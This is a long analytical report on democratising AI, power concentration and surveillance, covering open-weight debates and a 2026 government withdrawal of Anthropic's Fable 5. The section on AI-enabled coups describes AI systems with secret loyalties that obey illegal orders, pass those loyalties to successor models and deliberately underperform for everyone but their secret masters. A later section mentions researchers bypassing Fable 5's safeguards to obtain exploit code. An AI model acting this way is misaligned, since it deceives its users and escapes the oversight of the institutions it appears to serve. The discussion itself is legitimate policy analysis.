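# Democratisation of AI, concentration of power and surveillance

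## What democratisation, concentrated power and surveillance mean

The democratisation of artificial intelligence (AI) means spreading AI systems, or control over them, among many people instead of leaving both to a few companies and governments. One political argument for it is that if nearly everybody can use advanced AI, no government, company or small group can dominate the rest. Opponents answer that AI strengthens surveillance and most benefits those who already hold data, computing power and force, so equal access may leave ordinary people more exposed than before.

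Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued for democratisation at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026), he called it "the only fair and safe path forward" and rejected a trade that some people would accept, effective totalitarianism in return for a cure for cancer. Rediff and NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026) both quote him as saying that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". In the same speech he asked for urgent regulation. He also warned, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman warns open-source AI could enable pathogens*, that freely available biological models could help people create new diseases, so his idea of democratisation did not include giving everyone every capability.

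*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes the opposite case, in which states concentrate power through AI surveillance and automated administration. It reports that democratic governments have also considerably increased their spending on AI surveillance.

Other speakers in Delhi used the same language to mean different things. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said that AI "must be democratised" and spoke of inclusion. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, objected to a handful of countries and a few billionaires deciding AI's future. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which 87 countries endorsed, including the United States and China, has a passage on "democratizing AI resources" that covers affordability, connectivity and access, but not who makes decisions about AI.

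### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted the ways in which AI companies use the phrase and found four.

- Democratisation of use makes AI systems available to many people and organisations, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or, in some regions, better internet connections.
- Democratisation of development lets more people help to design and build the systems. More than 1,000 volunteers, for instance, spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
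- Democratisation of profits spreads the money. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind firms that sign it to give away a meaningful part of their profits once those profits pass a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.
- Democratisation of governance gives many people a say in decisions about how AI is built and used, by way of referendums, public hearings or citizens' assemblies whose members come from a lottery.

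These forms of democratisation can conflict. Suppose a country holds a referendum on an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a chemist could also use to find new poisons. Few people outside the pharmaceutical industry would gain much from having the tool themselves, and the voters decide that only licensed laboratories may run it. Their vote democratises governance but restricts use and development. Seger and colleagues raise the possibility that a tool's benefits can spread even when access to the tool is restricted, so the medicines can still reach everyone who needs them.

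Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over wide use, wide participation in development and shared profits, which are good when the people affected want them. They suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" say "broad accessibility" instead. Someone who fears domination could reply that the referendum leaves the drug tool with the licensed laboratories and the state that licenses them, and that wide access might protect people if voting stops working. The ranking does not really answer that worry, because it explains what gives the word "democratisation" its moral weight without showing which arrangement would survive a bad government.

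Companies easily shift from one meaning of democratisation to another. Emad Mostaque, as head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended its decision to publish its models by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". This sounds like a demand for democratic governance, but as Seger and colleagues remark, he did not say who should make such a decision, or how.

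The vocabulary has not settled since. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, still find the phrase attached to "different and possibly conflicting goals". They write only about governance, and the earliest decision they would open to the public is whether to build a given system at all. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, describes how Altman was also promoting "democratic AI" in July 2026 in a geopolitical sense, as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. A democracy could win that race without sharing its AI with anyone. The dispute over domination is mostly about use and governance.

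### What access consists of

Hosted access means using a model that runs on its provider's computers. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer. The provider can monitor that use and can withdraw the service.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Publishing them is hard to undo. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the gap is called the capability lag.

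Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a trained model. A downloaded model is of limited use to someone without enough of it. An early image model such as Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer's graphics chip, but large models need far more computing power.

Besides equipment, people lack knowledge and staff, according to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), which concludes that public access "does not guarantee democratization or the redistribution of power". Whether access redistributes power in a given case depends on what one means by power.

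### When power is concentrated

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt this to "the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours", even if others resist. Power is then concentrated when a few people can impose their will on the rest, who can neither check nor remove them.

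Some writers reserve the term for something worse. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement entrenches itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar describes a world where a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. On that definition, even a coup in the most powerful country would only be a step towards extreme concentration. Concentration within a single country can meet the plainer definition.

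A person can gain power without taking it from anyone else. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this distinction. It sent 24 language models, half of them American and half Chinese, 576 requests for help with gaining power, reducing another party's power, or gaining power by taking it from another party. The models refused 3.1% of the requests in which the user gained and nobody lost, 14.5% of those in which another party lost and the user gained nothing, and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from another party. In this last group, refusals rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The distinction is evidently clear enough to sort requests by, though refusal rates measure how chatbots respond and not who ends up with power.

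AI can empower people and concentrate power at the same time, although Altman said in Delhi that "we can choose to either empower people or concentrate power". Stead and Hobbs give the example of a developer that makes its AI widely available, captures almost all of the economic benefit and ends up in a dominant position. Every user of that AI can do more than before, but the developer may still be able to overrule them all.

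Market share is a poor guide to how concentrated power is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites this figure to argue that when one of these services fails, many companies may fail with it, but the figure does not show whether customers could leave. Market share can turn into power, however. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm which dominates its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it, so each kind of power reinforces the other. The study also describes how a country that does nearly all the refining of some material can decide who gets an export licence, a kind of power that no firm's market share measures.

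Wealth is also distinct from power. The three richest men in the world hold around $1 trillion, according to 80,000 Hours, but no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and a very rich person can still lose a lawsuit or a vote on taxes. Discussions of AI risk often treat wealth and power as one issue. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Yet a ruler who answers to nobody could democratise the profits of AI by sharing them generously, without giving up any power. Altman's imagined trade of freedom for a cancer cure would likewise give people a benefit of AI without giving them power.

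Lawful authority is not concentrated power so long as appeals, elections and a free press can correct it. This holds even though a court that jails a thief and a parliament that raises a tax both impose their will on people who resist. Anthropic draws a similar line in its "constitution", the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage under which Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. "Illegitimate" has to mean more than "illegal", because people who control a legislature can make their own next steps legal.

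A hypothetical case shows how the definition applies: nine out of ten people use the same company's AI assistant because they like it. If rivals offer something nearly as good and switching takes an afternoon, the company has little power over anyone, because users will leave when it tries to impose something on them. It gains power once hospitals, schools and ministries have built their work around the assistant, or once the rivals have closed. Stead and Hobbs call this technological dependency and count it among the ways power becomes entrenched. The company's power depends on how hard it is to switch, which can increase for years while its market share stays the same.

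In the other case, a government wins a fair election with 55% of the vote. It then replaces the judges, obtains everyone's phone records and uses software to flag anyone who starts to organise against it. Parliament approves each step. Elections still take place, but the opposition's organisers keep losing their jobs and permits beforehand. Although this government came to power lawfully and once had a real majority, its power is concentrated from the moment voters can no longer remove it. That moment is hard to date, because a government that wins five times in a row may just be popular, and perhaps only a serious attempt to remove it would show whether voters still can.

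Having powerful AI would not by itself produce either outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain why the available means of correction would fail. Stead and Hobbs offer a possible explanation. Rulers have always needed generals, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI could do much of their work.

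### What counts as surveillance

Surveillance is collecting and analysing information about people to influence, manage or punish them. For example, cameras record the faces at a demonstration. Software matches the faces to an identity register and picks out everyone who also came last time. An official then acts on the list by ordering a police visit or refusing a permit. Each step can fail separately, and an archive that nobody has time to search or a list that nobody uses does little direct harm. But people who expect a police visit may stay at home even if it never comes.

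A provider of hosted AI can take the same steps when it logs requests, scans them for misuse and suspends accounts, for reasons most people would probably approve of. Seger and colleagues say one attraction of wide release is that developers learn how people use and misuse their products. Expanding hosted access therefore also increases the number of people the provider can observe.

Targeted surveillance begins with a named suspect, as when the police get a warrant for one person's phone. Mass surveillance covers a whole population, and suspects are identified afterwards. A state that records everybody's calls and then arrests forty organisers has carried out mass surveillance, because it collected data on everyone, however few people it arrested. Stead and Hobbs name both mass surveillance and targeted political repression as means of political disempowerment, and the two work together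 when a state uses mass surveillance to identify the people it will repress.

Surveillance and concentrated power are different things. A government can watch its people closely and still lose elections, and for most of history tyrants ruled without cameras. But surveillance can help a government stay in power. People who want to remove it must first find one another and organise, and a government that can see them doing so has a chance to stop them early.

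### The two promises in OpenAI's principles

On 26 April 2026, two months after the Delhi summit, OpenAI published five principles, the first of which is democratisation. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says that a handful of companies could hold future power by controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or that people could hold it "in a decentralized way". OpenAI promises to resist the consolidation of power, which it says means both giving everyone access to AI and ensuring that key decisions are made "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", not only inside AI labs.

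One of these promises is about use and the other is about governance, and OpenAI could keep either without the other. The access promise is fairly easy to check. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India at the time of the summit, according to NDTV, but using it gave none of them a vote on what OpenAI trains, releases or withdraws. Conversely, OpenAI could hand a decision to a citizens' assembly, which might order it to withhold a model.

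For the governance promise Altman names no procedure. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for judging promises of this kind, by how much of a decision has actually left the company's hands:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after a public process has advised it |
| 2 | A public process, unless the company amends or vetoes the result under rules fixed in advance |
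| 3 | A public process, with binding results |
| 4 | As at level 3, and the process starts automatically when a set condition arises |
| 5 | A democratic system that also decides when and how to hold such processes |

Companies have experimented near the bottom of this scale. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for a model to follow, and Anthropic later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it released. This is about level 1, because the public informed the decision.

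OpenAI's fifth principle, adaptability, shows why the level matters. Altman can imagine periods in which the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". By September 2026, according to the summary accompanying Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals 'two ways AI progress could go very badly'* (2026), he was talking of a "narrow middle path" between moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate. Given what Altman said in Delhi about pathogens, restricting access may well be right in some of those periods. But it is the same kind of choice that the voters made about the drug tool, and OpenAI promises only to be transparent about when, how and why it changes its principles, which is compatible with level 0. Altman may have meant ordinary legislation by the democratic process, and Seger and colleagues do count legislation as a democratic method. In that case,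 whether the promise of a democratic process comes true depends more on legislatures than on OpenAI.

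## The argument that broad access prevents domination

The hope behind OpenAI's promise of access goes back at least to George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the British weekly Tribune on 19 October 1945, about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Orwell complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had barely touched the most urgent question, which was how difficult the bomb was to make. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

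The musket fits the rule well. It was fairly efficient, and so simple that workshops almost anywhere could produce it. Orwell thought this combination made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could make it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence, "sometimes with success". The American revolutionaries also relied on French money, gunpowder and warships, but Orwell claimed only that the musket gave them a chance.

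The end of the Soviet Union does not fit Orwell's prediction. He expected two or three super-states to own the bomb, tacitly agree never to use it on each other, and rule the rest of the world in an epoch as "horribly stable" as the ancient slave empires. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he did not consider what would happen if one of them collapsed. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB joined an attempt to seize power in a state with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The warheads were useless against a crowd in Moscow, so the plotters needed soldiers, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. The coup failed within three days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union no longer existed.

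Orwell allowed for exceptions, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". But the Soviet case suggests more generally that the price of the best weapon can matter less than whether rulers still need other people's help to stay in power.

### Five premises

Applied to AI, Orwell's thought becomes the argument that broad access prevents domination. It needs five premises:

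1. Exclusive access to a decisive capability lets its holders dominate.
2. Broad access ends that exclusivity.
3. People who gain access can use it to resist domination, and will.
4. Access does not strengthen the powerful by more than it strengthens everyone else.
5. Misuse by the many does not provoke a worse concentration of power.

Exclusive access here means that a small group has AI capabilities nobody else can match. Premise 2 fails if the public gets something weaker than what the group keeps. Orwell noted that people had once expected radio to bring nations together, but it had ended up insulating them from one another. Very few of the millions of people who owned a receiver had a transmitter.

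Premise 4 can fail even when everyone has the same AI. For example, a protest movement and a police force might both obtain software that can read a million messages an hour, but only the police would have that many messages to read. Premise 5 fails if a few people use AI to do something terrible and a frightened public then accepts rule by decree.

The argument also depends on the assumption that exclusive access is the main way a small group could come to dominate. Even if exclusive access leads to domination, it does not follow that ending it prevents domination, because a group might come to dominate in other ways.

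The report discusses premises 1 and 3 first, then the other three in turn. Those three depend on what users really control, how AI changes surveillance and how states react to misuse.

### Exclusive access and AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a detailed case for premise 1. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems. Forethought estimates that a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system by 2030. Nothing close to such AI existed when the paper came out in April 2025, so its case consists of reasoning and scenarios, with some support from the history of ordinary coups.

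One of the three risk factors Forethought names is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly takes its orders from one leader. In one of its scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will obey illegal orders from the head of state.

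Another is secret loyalty, where AI appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models could pass the loyalty on to the models they build, and the army could eventually buy one of them. Forethought conceded that in 2025 nobody could easily have done this to a prominent model unnoticed, because it would have taken a lot of work by many people. The danger grows as AI takes over that work.

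The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink because training costs are rising, the first project to automate its own research could pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Access may also shrink within a project. Executives or officials could reserve dangerous capabilities for themselves, and they would no longer need a large research staff with its own access. They could attempt a coup by secretly designing and building weapons, even if the army had bought no AI. They might not need many weapons, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

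Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to obtain. A president with an AI adviser that nobody else could match might ask it how to get loyal systems into the army despite objections, then use it to check whether those systems were loyal enough for a coup. A chief executive could hide loyalties that outside auditors with weaker AI could not find. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access. If a model performed at its best for the people it secretly served and deliberately worse for everyone else, a small group would have exclusive access even though the whole country appeared to use the same AI.

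The most useful passage for advocates of openness is Forethought's brief argument that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had these capabilities, because "different actors could keep each other in check". Forethought therefore proposes sharing strong capabilities among several independent parties, but it would not give military capabilities to the public.

History gives premise 1 weaker support. The United States alone had the atomic bomb, then the most destructive weapon ever made, from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union installed communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and American leaders could not keep the communists from taking power in Prague. They had few bombs at first, and they could have used them only by killing enormous numbers of people for an aim that their own voters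 did not demand. An AI that plans, persuades and hacks would be much easier to use quietly, so the comparison may understate the danger.

There has already been a mild test of this with AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had unprecedented capabilities for cyberattacks, and it restricted access to selected organisations. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that such restrictions concentrate power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies, while governments neglect to strengthen the systems that attackers would target. For a while Anthropic and its chosen partners did have nearly exclusive access, but this did not put the company beyond its government's reach. In June the Trump administration effectively forced two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Top AI companies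 say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

So premise 1 is plausible if the lead is large and lasting and its holders can act on it without help from people who might refuse. Every army still needs human soldiers. If that changes, acting without such help will become much easier. Forethought treats such a change as fundamental, because rulers now have to share power with the people they depend on, and loyal AI workers would end that dependence.

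If a third of a country's train drivers, tax officials and soldiers stayed at home in protest today, the government would have to negotiate and might fall. If AI drove the trains, collected the taxes and guarded the ministries, the government could ignore the strike. Access to the best AI model in the world would help the strikers write better leaflets, find legal errors in the government's decrees and organise faster, but the trains would still run. The strikers had power because the government needed their work, and wider access to AI would not make it need them again. Rulers who no longer needed people's work could even discard the allies who had helped them into power.

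Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is much higher with a single leading AI project, but still serious with several equally capable ones. A head of state could procure loyal systems from any of them. Preventing that depends on how institutions build and command their AI, for instance on whether military systems refuse illegal orders. The argument for broad access has a gap here, because having a capable model at home gives a citizen no direct influence over how institutions do this.

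### The case for open models

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made an early and forceful case for broad access. Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He argued that such models are general-purpose tools, like computers or pens, and that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will be used harmlessly. He concluded that regulators who want that guarantee must deny people access to the model itself and allow them only a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

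People with the full model can study it, retrain it and use it to build a better one. Howard argued that if AI became extremely powerful, unequal access to the full model would divide society into "haves" and "have-nots", and the board that issued the licences could become the most powerful group in the world. He proposed asking instead what would happen if everyone got the full power of AI, as Enlightenment thinkers had asked about education and the vote. He assumed that most people would use it "to create, and to protect".

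Howard also argued that restrictions would not contain AI models. People could copy a model, steal it or obtain it by blackmail, and a determined rival could train its own for around $100 million. His "haves" therefore include organised criminals, most governments and anyone with a friend at the right company. A group that large and divided seems unlikely to dominate everyone else together. The essay is more convincing as a warning that restrictions would leave law-abiding people with the weakest tools than as a forecast that a few companies would rule. Rising training costs have since made a small group of leaders more likely and made it harder for others to train a rival model. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

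Howard argues that restricting AI would lead to surveillance. The chips in gaming computers can also train AI, and their owners could pool them over the internet, so a government enforcing limits on training would have to monitor private computers. People who reject premise 5 expect surveillance to follow instead from letting dangerous AI spread. Both could be right, in which case neither policy would avoid surveillance.

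By July 2026 many companies supported the case for openness. That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against Chinese open models, including sanctions on laboratories it accused of stealing American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Palantir, which sells to armies and intelligence agencies. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including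 Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX.

The signatories' argument is mostly about markets. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one. Open weights also create competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. The signatories expect this competition to keep the gains from AI out of "a few hands". Customers keep control of their data and do not become locked into one provider.

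The rest of the letter is about security. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

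This supports premise 2 with respect to companies. A hospital that can run its own model has less to fear from a supplier that doubles its prices, but it is no safer from a security ministry, and the letter does not discuss governments that turn on their own people. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) makes the political argument that the letter lacks. He argues that democracy and open science both involve distrust of concentrated power, and that a company that controls access to the most advanced AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He grants that many leaders of these companies are thoughtful people, but "good intentions are not a governance system". Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter.

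Most of the signatories have money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia will sell more chips if more organisations run their own models, while big customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. Yoav Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that Nvidia benefits when its customers are too small to develop their own chips. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome the "price pressure" from Chinese models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI, which had recently had to work closely with the government before releasing a model, fears that officials will dictate what it may offer. Hugging Face makes its money from a platform for sharing models. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, counts academics among those with an interest in open models and says that his own research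 depends on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 22 July 2026) noted that companies with closed models also stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI signed the letter within days. Anthropic did not, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of using safety to defend its business. Nearly everyone in this dispute stands to gain or lose from the outcome, so their motives are weak evidence of who is right.

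### Models trained in secret

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He said he had never wanted a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biological weapons as a likely counterexample.

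He argued that banning open models would do nothing about the threat that worries him most. An authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train "in secret" and give only to China's army, for its drones, and to its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

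Amodei was arguing against a ban, but his point is also a serious objection to premise 2. Even if everyone has access to published models, someone can still have exclusive access to an unpublished one. A government that trains models in secret can also download everything others publish, so it starts from at least the public's level.

Amodei's remedies address only part of the problem. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and make safety tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models. Stopping distillation would also protect Anthropic's own products, whatever his reasons for it. A democracy could also produce a secret model, and export controls on chips would not prevent that. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an elected head of state cites national security to bring all frontier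 AI development under a new agency, then keeps the best capabilities for personal use.

A good answer for the letter's signatories is that a secret model might exist with or without openness, but openness makes everyone else stronger when a government starts to use it. Suppose a security ministry has a model that finds a thousand flaws in the software of ordinary phones. If the only comparable models belong to three companies, phone makers and foreign researchers need permission from those companies, and from the governments with authority over them, to look for the same flaws. With an open model a few months behind the ministry's, they can find and repair many of the flaws without asking anybody. The ministry's advantage would then be smaller, and premise 1 is plausible only when that advantage is large.

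This answer seems right, and Kimi K3 shows that open models can come close to the published frontier, but it weakens the conclusion from "broad access prevents domination" to "broad access makes domination harder". Two things could weaken it further. Forethought warns that once AI speeds up its own development, a delay of a few months could amount to an enormous difference in capability. People also need computing power to run the models they download. In August Amodei wrote on X that AI by its nature tends to concentrate power, because it improves so much with scale. He thinks open weights help somewhat but mostly move power towards those with the most computing power and chips, roughly the leading AI laboratories and perhaps their hardware suppliers.

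*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei called this kind of choice false because fair institutions can also spread power. A court, for example, may seem stuffy and elitist, but it protects vulnerable people better than a mob does.

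That is true while the courts work. The argument for broad access is most attractive as a safeguard in case they stop working, when a government has captured the judges and regulators and people have only what is already on their own computers. Whether broad access would protect people in that situation depends on premise 3.

### Whether people could and would resist

A downloaded model needs computing power and something for its output to affect, just as a rifle needs ammunition and someone willing to fire it. The clearest examples of AI helping to hold a powerful group in check involve organisations. An auditor with AI as good as a company's own may find secret loyalties that a weaker system would miss. Members of a parliament with an AI adviser as good as the president's can see what a harmless-looking clause in a bill would allow. A ministry that uses models from two AI companies can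 use one to monitor the other.

These examples require access for many independent organisations, perhaps thousands, but not for everybody, so they support much less than publishing every model. A defender of open weights can reply that someone planning to seize power would begin with the list of approved organisations, closing some and staffing others with friends. Nobody can recall a published model, and this permanence alarms critics of open weights but also makes them useful as insurance.

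It is harder to establish that people would be willing to use AI to resist domination. Howard's assumption that most people would use AI to create and protect is a reason to expect little misuse, but people who do no harm may still not resist a ruler who uses force. Resistance is most dangerous for those who start it, and it usually succeeds only if many others join. People could use a model to find out how many of their neighbours are ready to act, though the same information might also reach the police. Some people would also use their access to support the ruler, as royalists did with muskets.

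Howard cites one encouraging case, from the writer Rebecca Solnit. After the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, public anger at Mexico's one-party system led to a rebirth of civil society. So people will organise when their institutions fail them, and in Mexico they did so without any decisive technology. But the ruling party kept the presidency until 2000, and its officials were people who could tire or change sides.

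People can restrain a ruler by refusing to help or by threatening to do damage. The KGB unit in Moscow restrained the plotters of 1991 by refusing. If loyal AI makes refusal harmless to rulers, resisters will have to rely more on damage, such as disabling drones or breaking into a ministry's computers. But a model that let ordinary people damage a government with advanced AI of its own would probably also let them damage a hospital or a power grid. Orwell noticed the same problem with the atomic bomb. He wrote that if it had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state or "plunged us back into barbarism".

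Premises 3 and 5 are therefore in tension. The better people can resist by force, the more they have to fear from one another, and the easier it becomes for a government to justify watching them all. Purely protective uses largely avoid this problem, since someone who fixes a security flaw in a phone threatens nobody, so the case that broad access prevents domination is strongest for these uses. How much broad access can achieve through protection alone depends on whether the people who need protection can get a capable model and keep it running.

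## What users control under hosted access and downloadable models

A newspaper that expects trouble from its government might want AI to search ten thousand leaked documents. It could pay for hosted access to one of the best models. It could also rent computers from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on them, or buy a machine, download the model and keep everything in the office. All of these count as broad access, but they leave the newspaper in control of different things:

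| | Hosted access | Open weights on rented computers | Open weights on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the queries? | The provider | Potentially the company that owns the computers | Nobody else, unless someone seizes or hacks the machine |
| Who can withdraw the service? | The provider, or a government with authority over it | The owner of the computers, but the user can take the model elsewhere | Nobody, short of taking the machine |
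| How capable is the model? | As good as any on the market, within the provider's restrictions | Some months behind | Some months behind on expensive hardware, much weaker on a phone or laptop |
| How many copies can the user run? | As many as the provider allows and the user can pay for | As many as the user can rent | Usually one or a few |

Someone who rents computers can install the model on a bare machine or send requests to a company that already runs it. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the big cloud companies offer open-weight models in the second way, alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is much like ordinary hosted access for the user, except that if the company raises its prices or closes the account, a competitor may offer exactly the same model. Much open-model use works this way. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues,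 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled through its programming interface at the end of March.

Premise 2 of the argument for broad access was that broad access ends exclusivity. Most people have access through a hosted service, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly that access can end.

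### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

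Anthropic cut off every customer from Fable 5, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and that every one could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the order took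 Fable 5 away from its users while the same capability remained available in other models.

Users had little information with which to contest the order, because the government did not publish its text, reasons or legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about chips for particular Chinese buyers, but one covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

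People disagreed about the motive for the order. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and some people saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic should have expected the government to believe its public claims about how dangerous its model was.

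On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. For the next few days those organisations could use the model while the public could use neither version. One private order and one exemption were enough to create this exclusive access, though it was small in scale, brief and meant for defence.

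The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report any malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the order. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company affected.

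Under hosted access, people can use a model only as long as the provider and the provider's government both allow it. A hospital in Munich that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access on a Friday evening because a foreign government sent a letter that the hospital could not read or appeal against. If the hospital had run Kimi K2.7 on its own server, it would have been unaffected. Some European lawmakers called the foreign government's power to cut off access a "kill switch". A government could use the same procedure to take AI away from its critics, though the episode may reassure people who mainly fear AI companies.

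### What providers can see and whom they tell

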